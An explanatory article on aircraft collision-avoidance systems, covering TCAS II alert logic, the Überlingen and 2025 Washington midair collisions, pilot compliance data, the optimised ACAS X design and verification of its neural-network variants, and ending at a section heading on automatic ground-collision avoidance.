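TCAS II relies on transponders, the radio devices that aircraft use to answer air traffic control radar. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the distance to each one from the delay in its reply. A signal takes about 37 microseconds to travel 3 nautical miles and back. The reply usually includes the other aircraft's altitude, and a directional antenna gives its approximate bearing. The computer uses successive replies to calculate how fast the two aircraft are closing, both along the line between them and vertically. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

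The main measure of danger is tau, the aviation version of time to collision, based on the straight-line distance between the aircraft. A second value, vertical tau, is the difference in altitude divided by the vertical closing speed. Both have to pass a test before TCAS II issues an alert. The first alert is a traffic advisory, a caution announced as "Traffic, traffic", which asks the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. The second is a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. The thresholds depend on altitude:

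| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft |

TCAS II gives only traffic advisories below about 1,000 ft above the ground. Its time thresholds are shorter at low altitude because aircraft near airports routinely fly closer together, and longer ones would produce more nuisance alerts.

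If two aircraft are flying level at 8,000 ft and closing at 480 knots, the traffic advisory comes at 40 s, when they are 5.3 nautical miles apart, and the resolution advisory at 25 s, when they are 3.3 miles apart. At 3 miles, tau is 3/480 of an hour, or 22.5 s, which is below the 25 s threshold. The aircraft must also meet a vertical test, which at this altitude requires them to be less than 600 ft apart vertically or to have a vertical tau below 25 s.

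The vertical test is a common source of nuisance alerts. If one aircraft descends at 3,000 ft per minute to level off 1,000 ft above another, vertical tau falls to 25 s when it is 1,250 ft above, and TCAS II can issue a resolution advisory even though the pilot is about to level off. At 1,500 ft per minute, vertical tau would not reach 25 s until the aircraft were 625 ft apart, and the descending aircraft levels off before then. International guidance is therefore to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 ft per minute in the last 2,000 ft before leveling off. The FAA found that many airlines were reluctant to tell crews to do this, partly because the autopilot's faster profile saves fuel. Later software can delay an alert to the level aircraft by up to five seconds in case the other one levels off.

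Tau also works poorly when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft closing at 20 knots would be only 0.14 nautical miles (about 840 ft) apart when tau reached 25 s. TCAS II therefore adds a minimum distance. Between 5,000 and 10,000 ft, an intruder within 0.55 nautical miles meets the horizontal test for a resolution advisory however slowly it is approaching.

### Choosing and coordinating the manoeuvre

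TCAS II first selects a direction. It projects the intruder's path to the closest point of approach, simulates its own aircraft climbing and descending, and compares the vertical separation each would produce. It selects a manoeuvre that does not cross the intruder's altitude if that achieves the separation in the table. It then selects the gentlest sufficient instruction, which may be only to level off or to avoid descending.

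These simulations assume that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds, accelerates vertically at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity and reaches 1,500 ft per minute. In the example, a crew that does this gains about 460 ft before the aircraft meet, which exceeds the system's target of 350 ft. A crew that takes 10 seconds to respond gains about 335 ft. If the other aircraft does nothing, the pilot can therefore respond only about five seconds later than assumed and still reach the target.

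If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units exchange messages once a second. The first unit to select a climb sends a message restricting the other to downward advisories. Occasionally both select the same direction at the same moment, and the unit with the higher transponder address, a unique identification number, then reverses its choice.

The computer keeps checking the encounter after the first advisory. If the intruder's manoeuvres defeat the escape, TCAS II can strengthen the instruction to 2,500 ft per minute, or reverse it, announcing "Climb, climb now" or "Descend, descend now". The system is designed for pilots to respond to either change within 2.5 seconds. Once the aircraft have enough vertical separation, it weakens the instruction to limit the deviation from the assigned altitude, and after they pass it announces "Clear of conflict".

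### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were converging at 36,000 ft over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS coordinated its instructions as designed, instructing the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing descended, but the Tupolev's crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend as well. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes.

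German investigators found that the controller, who was working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, both crews received their resolution advisories. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the advisory was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend, because the radar screen did not show what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, which came 36 seconds after the advisories.

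The aircraft could have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The controller's plan would have taken the Tupolev below a level Boeing, and the TCAS plan would have taken it above a descending one. Instead, the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended on a collision course.

Earlier incidents had pointed to this danger. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one captain followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. In *ACAS Bulletin 1*, Law (2002) described another conflict between a controller's avoiding instruction and a resolution advisory, involving two aircraft at about 7,000 ft. Law, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was preparing the bulletin when the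 Überlingen collision happened.

International rules now give the resolution advisory priority. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) reminds pilots that they must follow it immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control. This is partly because TCAS updates its calculation every second and coordinates with the other aircraft, whereas a controller may not know that an advisory exists. FAA guidance allows pilots to decline an advisory if following it would endanger the flight or if they can see the intruder clearly enough to ensure separation. A crew that declines takes responsibility for avoiding the collision. Once a crew reports that it is responding, the controller must not give it a contrary instruction.

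Engineers also changed the software. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that the Tupolev was not complying and had reversed the Boeing's instruction from descend to climb. The version in use at the time could reverse an advisory, but *TCAS II version 7.1* describes cases in which the older version failed to do so while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 ft vertically. Version 7.1, published in 2008, added logic for these cases. It also replaced the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster.

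### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They studied 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and, leaving out a type that radar data could not assess, judged the responses in two ways:

| Response 8 seconds after the advisory | Strict method | Method allowing for reaction time |
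|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No clear response | No separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. This is too demanding, because even a pilot who responds exactly as TCAS assumes needs 5 seconds to react and another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 ft per minute from level flight. The method also classifies a response as opposite if the aircraft is still climbing after an instruction to level off, even if the pilot has begun to reduce the climb. The second method calculates what the aircraft could have achieved by the time of the check, which eliminates nearly all the "opposite" classifications.

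Crews complied much less with instructions to climb or descend. They correctly followed at most about a third of these, whichever method Michalski and Drozdowski used and however long they allowed for a response. Crews often already intend to level off when told to, whereas an instruction to climb or descend may require them to reverse their vertical direction. Late or weak responses also appeared to reduce separation, but the sample was small. Among close encounters with a climb advisory, the aircraft passed 643 ft apart in the one case where the crew followed it, an average of 331 ft apart in 11 cases with weak responses, and an average of 268 ft apart in eight with opposite responses.

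Pilots report fewer failures than the radar study found. *TCAS RA Survey*, which drew about 3,800 responses, estimated that crews do not follow around 11% of advisories. The most common reason (45% of cases) was that they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. In another 15%, the advisory ended before they could respond. The two studies may differ because radar data cannot show what the pilots saw, or because pilots may not know that they responded too slowly or too weakly. The high rate of weak responses in the radar study makes the second explanation plausible.

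Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that connects TCAS to the autopilot and the guidance display. With the second, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre under the crew's supervision, rather than TCAS only advising the crew what to do. This removes most of the variation in human reaction time. IATA planned to include the second compliance measure in its flight-data service from 2025, which would let airlines compare their crews' performance using aircraft data.

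### Why designers replaced the rules

Engineers added many rules and exceptions to TCAS II over decades of testing and service, but its basic forecast still assumes that both aircraft continue in a straight line and that pilots respond in a standard way. The compliance figures show how often pilots do not respond that way.

The forecast also produces many nuisance alerts. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that most resolution advisories in US monitoring data occurred during normal and safe operations. Aircraft flying under visual rules with an intentional vertical separation of 500 ft accounted for 51%, airport traffic patterns for 15%, approaches to parallel runways for 12%, and aircraft that controllers were keeping 1,000 ft apart for 6%. Satellite navigation would let aircraft fly closer together, and the existing rules would then alert even more often.

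Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its partners therefore designed a replacement called ACAS X. They described the encounter mathematically, assigned a penalty to each undesirable outcome and had a computer find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. These computed actions took the place of written rules for when to alert.

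### How ACAS X computes a decision

The mathematical description is a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. For ACAS X it has four parts:

- The states describe the aircraft's relative position, their vertical speeds and the advisory already in force. An adequate model may need 10 million of them.
- The actions are the possible resolution advisories, together with giving none.
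- The transition probabilities describe where the aircraft may be a second later. They allow for changes in the intruder's path and for pilots who respond early, late or not at all.
- The costs are large for a near mid-air collision and small for issuing an advisory, with additional costs for strengthening or reversing one.

The best action minimises the immediate cost plus the average cost of what follows. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, then

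J(s) = minimum over actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ]

where C is the immediate cost, P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. Dynamic programming solves this equation backwards in time. The cost at the moment of possible collision is known, so the computer can calculate the cost one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on.

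A small invented example shows how this calculation produces an alert threshold. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a collision and 1 for each step with an advisory in force. We divide altitude into blocks. Two aircraft start in the same block, and they collide if they are in the same block when they meet. Without an advisory, our aircraft has an 80% chance of staying in its block, a 10% chance of drifting up one block, and a 10% chance of drifting down one. With a climb advisory, it has an 80% chance of rising one block, a 10% chance of rising two, and a 10% chance of staying where it is because the pilot does not respond.

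With one step left, doing nothing costs 0.8 × 100 = 80, and a climb costs 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. The computer stores 11 as the cost of that state, does the same for the other altitudes and moves back a step. For aircraft at the same altitude, the results are:

| Steps before the aircraft meet | Expected cost of no advisory | Expected cost of a climb advisory | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 11 | Climb |
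| 2 | 9.0 | 2.9 | Climb |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | Climb |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Wait |

Waiting is better with four steps left, because the aircraft may drift apart and there is still time to climb if they do not. The three-step threshold follows from the probabilities and penalties; nobody chose it. If the penalty for an advisory is 3 instead of 1, waiting is also better with three steps left.

The real calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the aircraft's computer uses this table instead of repeating the optimisation. Each second, it estimates the probability of each possible state from its sensor readings, looks up each action's score in those states, and selects the action with the best average score, weighted by those probabilities. Manufacturers can update the decisions by loading a new table without rewriting the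 software.

Some of the computed decisions surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the table sometimes delays the alert until it is clearer which will end up higher, because an immediate alert could send an aircraft in the wrong direction and require a reversal. In other cases, an aircraft climbing from below an intruder should continue through the intruder's altitude because too little time remains to stop the climb and pass underneath.

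The quality of the optimised decisions depends on how accurate the model is. Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to respond. The best action in the last 5 seconds is then to give no alert, because it would come too late to help. If the model allows for immediate responses, the solution includes these late alerts again. The model used for ACAS X assigns probabilities to a wide range of response delays. People also have to judge the relative penalties used in the optimisation. Experts reviewed the results of six rounds of simulation and adjusted the design after each, so ACAS X still relied on hand-tuning, but of the model and its penalties rather than of individual rules.

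### Simulated results against TCAS II

Mid-air collisions are too rare for two avoidance systems to be compared by their records in service. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet airliners at one per 100 million flight hours, a tenth of the 1970 rate, and credits the decline to better air traffic surveillance and other advances. The published comparisons therefore use simulated encounters, some replayed from recorded radar tracks and others generated from statistical models of air traffic.

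| Kochenderfer and colleagues' simulations | TCAS II | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 |
| Alerts with intentional 500 ft separation | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Alerts with intentional 1,000 ft separation | 2,023 | 444 |
| Alerts on parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X reduced the risk ratio for near mid-air collisions by about 46% compared with TCAS II while issuing 40% fewer alerts overall. Moving a threshold could not have improved both. ACAS X issued more alerts on parallel approaches because its model did not include that procedure. The system treated two aircraft descending side by side as a threat, although both crews intended to stay on their own paths.

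The comparison has limits beyond the accuracy of the traffic models. The recorded tracks included more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. Replaying these encounters can show which of those alerts ACAS X would avoid, but not how often it would alert when TCAS did not.

Pilot behaviour could also shrink the advantage, because better calculation cannot help a crew that does not act on an advisory. Suppose these risk ratios applied only when crews responded, and 9% of crews did not respond, as in the European radar data. If only one aircraft could manoeuvre and the crews that did not respond were in as much danger as the others, the risk ratios would rise to about 0.17 for TCAS II and 0.13 for ACAS X. The improvement would fall from 46% to 22%. This probably overstates the effect, since many pilots who ignore an advisory can see the other aircraft.

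### Neural networks for unmanned aircraft

*ACAS X*, from the US computing centre MGHPCC, lists versions of the system for airliners (Xa), large unmanned aircraft (Xu), small unmanned aircraft (sXu) and helicopters (Xr). The airliner version's table comes from optimisation against an explicit model, not from training on examples, although the source describes these versions as using machine learning. Machine learning in the narrower sense of training on examples was introduced in research on ACAS Xu.

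ACAS Xu can advise turns, so its table has to cover the distance, directions and speeds of both aircraft in the horizontal plane. An early version needed more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to approximate the table's values, which reduced the storage to a few megabytes. But a network also produces answers for the infinitely many situations between the ones used to train it, so engineers can't inspect every answer as they could every table entry, and some answers might be badly wrong.

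Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed *Reluplex*, a method for checking this mathematically, and applied it to 45 networks of 300 artificial neurons each. Each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, and once we know which neurons do which, the network reduces to a linear formula. Checking every combination is impractical, because 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex instead searches for an input that breaks a stated rule, splitting the problem into cases only where it has to. If no such input exists, the rule holds throughout the specified range, which test flights could not establish.

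Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks obey a rule against reporting "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching within a specified range of distances and speeds. For some other rules the search ran out of time, and in one case it found an input for which a network gave an advisory that broke the rule.

The proofs covered single decisions and did not show that a series of decisions would keep two aircraft apart. Bak and Tran examined whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance, ideal turns and an intruder that flies straight, they found starting positions from which the networks' advice led to a collision. Their result applies to the prototype networks, not to the airliner version of ACAS X, which uses a table. It shows that a system can leave the safety envelope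 even when every checked decision satisfies its rule.

### Deployment

TCAS II remains the standard equipment, and version 7.1 is compulsory in European airspace, but the system is not always available. The radar study covered about 122,000 airline flights over 14 days. Of these, 1.4% operated with TCAS off, broken or absent, and another 0.6% spent at least five minutes above 10,000 ft in a mode that gives only traffic advisories.

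ACAS Xa, the airliner version, has had a US equipment standard since February 2020. According to an undated FAA presentation, the agency stopped accepting applications to approve new TCAS II designs under the old standard in March 2022, but had not yet certified any equipment under the new one. NBAA (2024) reported that revised FAA guidance on operating collision-avoidance systems covered both generations. In a 2026 commentary, the International Federation of Airworthiness wrote that commercial aircraft already carry an approved "AI-augmented" system whose instructions take priority over a controller's. If this refers to ACAS Xa, it must have been certified after the FAA's presentation.

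Wide adoption in the United States would still need new rules. A bill summarised by the House Armed Services Committee would have the FAA set up a committee to develop recommendations for requiring ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. A March 2026 summary from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) describes legislation that would also require ACAS Xr on many civil helicopters in the busiest airspace. It would set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the technical standard that manufacturers need before they can build ACAS Xr.

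## The Washington collision of January 2025: alerts silenced near the ground

A collision near Washington on the night of 29 January 2025 prompted the push for this legislation. A PSA Airlines regional jet, flying for American Airlines, was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three in the helicopter died. The jet's TCAS II had detected the danger 19 seconds before impact, and a separate alert system in the control tower had detected it 26 seconds before.

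### The main cause was the helicopter route

Better alerts might have prevented the collision, but weak alerts were not its main cause. In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributes the accident first to the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not reviewed the route regularly and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The NTSB also blames the air traffic system's heavy reliance on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

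Three further causes were more immediate. The helicopter crew did not keep clear of the airliner, the tower team was overloaded, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be, so the helicopter was above the route's published maximum altitude. The limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft are listed only as contributing factors.

The danger was well known locally. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a working group at the control tower proposed moving or eliminating that part of the route, but the FAA did neither. The FAA also rejected a proposal to mark collision hot spots on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to ground movements. Six weeks after the accident, it removed that stretch of the route from its charts, which dealt with the hazard there without changing any alert.

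### The last two minutes

The airliner was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. They agreed, and the new approach took them across the helicopter route.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. It was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. Poor radio reception cut out the word "circling", which described the airliner's change of course. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported having the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller approved it. The NTSB thinks the instructor had probably developed a habit of giving this answer before identifying the aircraft.

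| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert starts in the control tower |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the airliner in sight |
| 19 | TCAS II announces "Traffic, traffic" in the airliner |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but a helicopter pilot presses the transmit switch and blocks most of the message |
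| 15 | The instructor pilot again reports the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation |
| 1 | The airliner's crew suddenly raises the nose |

The traffic advisory came on time. The aircraft were 1.05 nautical miles apart and closing at about 200 knots, which put them 19 seconds apart, and at that height TCAS II issues the advisory at about 20 seconds. The airliner was 448 ft above the ground and descended to 400 ft about six seconds later. Below 400 ft in a descent, TCAS II suppresses the spoken part of the advisory and shows only the word "TRAFFIC" on a display.

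PSA trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, so the pilots had to spot the helicopter before manoeuvring to avoid it. The captain was turning to line up with the runway, while the first officer was monitoring the approach and an airliner taking off from the crossing runway. For the first nine seconds after the advisory, city lights surrounded the helicopter, and it hardly moved in the pilots' view because the two aircraft were on a collision course.

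That left about ten seconds in which they had a reasonable chance of seeing it. According to FAA guidance, a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the collision course, decide what to do and complete the manoeuvre. So even a crew looking in the right direction would probably have been too late.

The airliner's crew could also hear the controller's messages to the helicopter, but not the helicopter's replies. The controller's messages would have suggested that the helicopter pilots could see the airliner and intended to avoid it. The cockpit recording does not show whether the airliner's crew noticed these messages.

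The helicopter had no collision-avoidance system or built-in traffic display. Its pilots carried tablets with a navigation app that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision. Army pilots usually strapped the tablets to their thighs and did not watch them while flying low along the Washington routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio. The app also gives no spoken traffic alerts below 250 ft, and the helicopter was only 9 ft above that limit 48 seconds before the collision.

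### Why TCAS II gives no instructions near the ground

TCAS II inhibits all resolution advisories below 900 ft above the ground in a descent and below 1,100 ft in a climb. The airliner was well below 900 ft when it received its traffic advisory, so the system could not follow it with an instruction to climb.

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, describes the inhibit as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. When engineers set the limits, aircraft waiting to take off could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could reduce these alerts, but the NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limits.

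Aircraft in flight also cause nuisance alerts. Airliners near airports often pass close to helicopters whose pilots have agreed to avoid them, and TCAS II has no information about such agreements. Even with the inhibits, ground receivers recorded about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of Reagan National in the two years to March 2025.

Other FAA data show how many more resolution advisories lower inhibits might produce. From October 2021 to December 2024, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month, or about 15,000 times in 39 months. None of these encounters ended in a collision. If lower inhibits had produced an additional advisory in just one encounter in ten, the monthly total would have risen from 15 to 54, and nearly all the added advisories would have been unnecessary.

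On the night of the accident, however, the inhibit blocked an instruction that could have saved both aircraft. Just above the inhibited altitudes, TCAS II's threshold for such an instruction is 15 seconds before a collision. If it had told the crew to climb at that point, and the pilot had responded as its designers assume, the airliner would have been about 260 ft higher at the time of the collision than on its original descent.

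Pilots may also misinterpret the absence of a resolution advisory. Investigators asked five PSA pilots about the altitudes at which TCAS II inhibits its alerts, and only one correctly gave the limit for resolution advisories. When no instruction follows a traffic advisory, a pilot who does not know this limit could reasonably conclude that the danger is not increasing.

### The controllers' conflict alert

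The tower's conflict alert runs three algorithms on radar data. Some predict the aircraft's paths, and others use their current positions. When any of them detects a conflict, an alarm sounds, the letters "CA" flash beside both aircraft on the radar display, and the pair appears in a list. The alert is the same whichever algorithm triggers it, so the controller has to work out how serious the conflict is.

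Controllers at Reagan National told investigators that they heard these alerts often, including for aircraft on diverging paths. The alarm is audible behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the half hour before the accident, although some of those transmissions picked up the same alert. Radar replays of the last 18 minutes show five separate activations, or about one every three and a half minutes.

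Other US facilities have similar numbers. The NTSB cites a 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues of 607 conflict alerts at 22 US air traffic facilities. Controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts in airport areas, and none of these cases led to an operational error. When controllers did act, they usually did so before the alert sounded. The NTSB gives an estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts and warns that rates this high may make controllers respond poorly to critical ones.

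The timing of the Washington controller's response does not support the conclusion that he had learned to ignore the alarm. He contacted the helicopter about six seconds after the alert began, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites an experiment in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect various abnormal events. The controller recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so it is unclear whether the alarm prompted him.

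The controller responded promptly but too weakly. FAA rules require a controller who recognises that two aircraft are dangerously close to issue a safety alert, which starts with the words "traffic alert" and, where feasible, advises an immediate turn, climb or descent. He instead asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, told them to pass behind it and accepted their assurance that they had it in sight. He did not warn the airliner's crew.

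By then he was responsible for 12 aircraft, because he alone was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters. The helicopter crew had already told him that they could see the airliner, and visual separation had worked many times before. The alarm sounded the same for harmless encounters, so it gave him little reason to doubt the crew. The NTSB recommends that the FAA make conflict alerts show how severe the danger is, and an FAA manager testified that available software improvements could add different colours or sounds.

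### Simulations with other equipment

Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped design ACAS X, simulated the encounter with several combinations of equipment. Its researchers used radar data and the NTSB's more precise reconstruction of the flight paths, and ran each combination at least 100 times with different errors in the aircraft's measurements of each other. The simulated pilots did not react to traffic advisories but always obeyed resolution advisories, responding to the first instruction after 5 seconds and to any later one after 3 seconds.

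The simulations did not represent the size of the aircraft, so the researchers counted near mid-air collisions instead of actual collisions. A near mid-air collision meant that two aircraft passed within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Lincoln Laboratory estimates that a collision is generally about a tenth as likely as a near mid-air collision.

| Equipment in the simulation | Lowest altitude for the airliner's resolution advisories | Reduction in near-collision risk |
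|---|---|---|
| Airliner with TCAS II | 300 ft | More than 65% |
| Airliner with ACAS Xa | 300 ft | More than 90% |
| Helicopter with ACAS Xr, airliner with TCAS II | Unchanged | More than 50% |

With its standard inhibits, ACAS Xa gave the airliner's crew a traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier than TCAS II but no resolution advisory. The traffic advisory would have come about 27 seconds before the collision, when the helicopter was still hard to distinguish from the city lights. The simulated pilots did not act on traffic advisories, so the 90% reduction came from the instructions to manoeuvre and not from the extra 8 seconds.

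Applying the 9% non-response rate from the European radar data, as before, would lower a 90% reduction to about 82%. The draft version of ACAS Xr stops giving alerts below 200 ft, so in some runs it could not alert the helicopter crew. Lincoln Laboratory found that lowering this limit to 100 ft would significantly increase the benefit.

The NTSB also examined ADS-B equipment. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position, altitude and speed at least once a second, and ADS-B In lets other aircraft receive this information. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020 but has never required ADS-B In. The helicopter was not broadcasting because its transponder settings were incorrect. This did not affect the outcome, since the airliner had no ADS-B In.

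Ground stations can also broadcast the radar positions of aircraft that lack ADS-B Out. With this data, ADS-B In with spoken alerts could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. The first alert would have been "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", so the pilots could have known where to look without checking a display.

This would have given the crew much more time, but less certainty about what to do. The helicopter would still have been difficult to see, and the FAA does not intend pilots to use these displays to deviate from a controller's clearance. The crew could have asked the controller about the helicopter or abandoned the landing. The NTSB concluded that better traffic information could have let them act earlier, but did not estimate how much this would have reduced the risk.

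### The case against lower inhibits

The Lincoln Laboratory simulations replayed only the collision encounter, so they could show that an instruction would have helped in that case, but not how many unnecessary instructions lower inhibits would cause on ordinary approaches. The NTSB's report gives no count of nuisance alerts from these simulations. It cites general FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. But the current ACAS Xa standard has the same inhibits as TCAS II, so those studies are probably weak evidence about alerts below 900 ft.

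A reader commenting on AVweb's *NTSB: DCA Midair Collision Was Preventable* argued that collision-avoidance systems have always given too many false alerts near airports. The reader doubted that ADS-B would change this unless aircraft also broadcast where they intended to go. An online comment is weak evidence, but the point about intentions is serious, because the same lack of information caused the extra ACAS X alerts on parallel approaches in the simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues.

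Alerts can also distract crews at a demanding moment. The NTSB had two PSA crews fly the approach to runway 33 in a simulator and gave them a traffic advisory at about the same place as in the accident. After looking for the traffic, one captain found that the aircraft was too high and abandoned the landing. Both pilots in that crew rated their workload 7 out of 10, which is defined as intolerable on the rating scale, while the other crew rated theirs 5 and 4.

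A resolution advisory would be easier to follow because pilots would not have to find the other aircraft first. But an unnecessary one could make a crew abandon a safe landing and climb through busy airspace without warning. On the night of the accident, another airliner was taking off from a runway that crossed the landing airliner's path.

The NTSB says newer technology may allow lower inhibit altitudes without more nuisance alerts. Transponders can identify aircraft on the ground, and ACAS X can use ADS-B data to predict paths more accurately. The agency asks the FAA to evaluate first whether lowering the limits is feasible, and to require the change only if the evaluation shows it is safe. This order seems right because we don't yet know how many resolution advisories a 300 ft limit would produce in a month of normal traffic. Running the software on recorded flights at busy airports could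 provide an estimate.

### Recommendations and legislation

In a letter of 17 February, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to make several other changes to cockpit alerts:

- Traffic advisories should announce where the other aircraft is, and displays should show which way it is heading.
- All aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out should also have ADS-B In, with alerts that the crew can hear.
- New and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS should have the appropriate version of ACAS X.
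- Helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports should carry ACAS Xr once its standard is published.

Lack of equipment is a serious obstacle. The NTSB reported in January 2026 that no ACAS Xa system was yet in operation, so the "AI-augmented" system described by the International Federation of Airworthiness was probably not ACAS Xa. No ACAS Xa hardware was available for the type of airliner in the accident, nor was there an approved ADS-B In product for it at the time of the collision.

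Some airlines are installing ADS-B In voluntarily. American Airlines has it on more than 300 Airbus A321s. *US-Fluggesellschaften rüsten Flugzeuge mit Anti-Kollisionssystem nach*, published by the trade publication airliners.de in September 2026, reported that the supplier Acron Technologies was in talks with most US airlines. Acron's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the claim, said the industry was not waiting for Congress.

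The FAA told the NTSB in November 2024 that existing ADS-B rules were adequate and that it would not pursue further requirements. After the accident, a senior FAA official testified that the agency supported requiring ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is required.

Congress has moved towards the same requirement. The Senate passed its ROTOR Act in December 2025 and the House passed its ALERT Act in April 2026. The two chambers then negotiated for months, particularly over military aircraft, and announced an agreement on 7 December 2026. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by 31 December 2031, and that the FAA would have to review helicopter routes nationwide.

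The agreement would narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without ADS-B Out on sensitive missions. Routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The Black Hawk was on a proficiency flight that the Army classed as sensitive because of its route and landing sites. A narrower exemption would not by itself correct faulty transponder settings. Investigators found that seven other helicopters in the same battalion had also stopped broadcasting because of a faulty setting.

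On collision avoidance, Walsh reports only that the FAA would have to develop a plan for advancing ACAS X, but mentions no requirement to lower the inhibits. The ADS-B In rule would give crews earlier information about nearby aircraft, but ADS-B In does not issue resolution advisories. Scripps News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported on 7 December that the final vote had not yet taken place.

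## Automatic ground-collision avoidance: a system that takes the controls

A terrain warning or a resolution advisory helps only if the pilot responds to it, and fighter pilots sometimes cannot. A tight turn subjects a pilot to several times the force of gravity, which drains blood from the brain and can cause unconsciousness. Pilots can also become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that they do not notice the ground approaching. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014, takes control in these situations, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

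### Why fighters needed more than a warning

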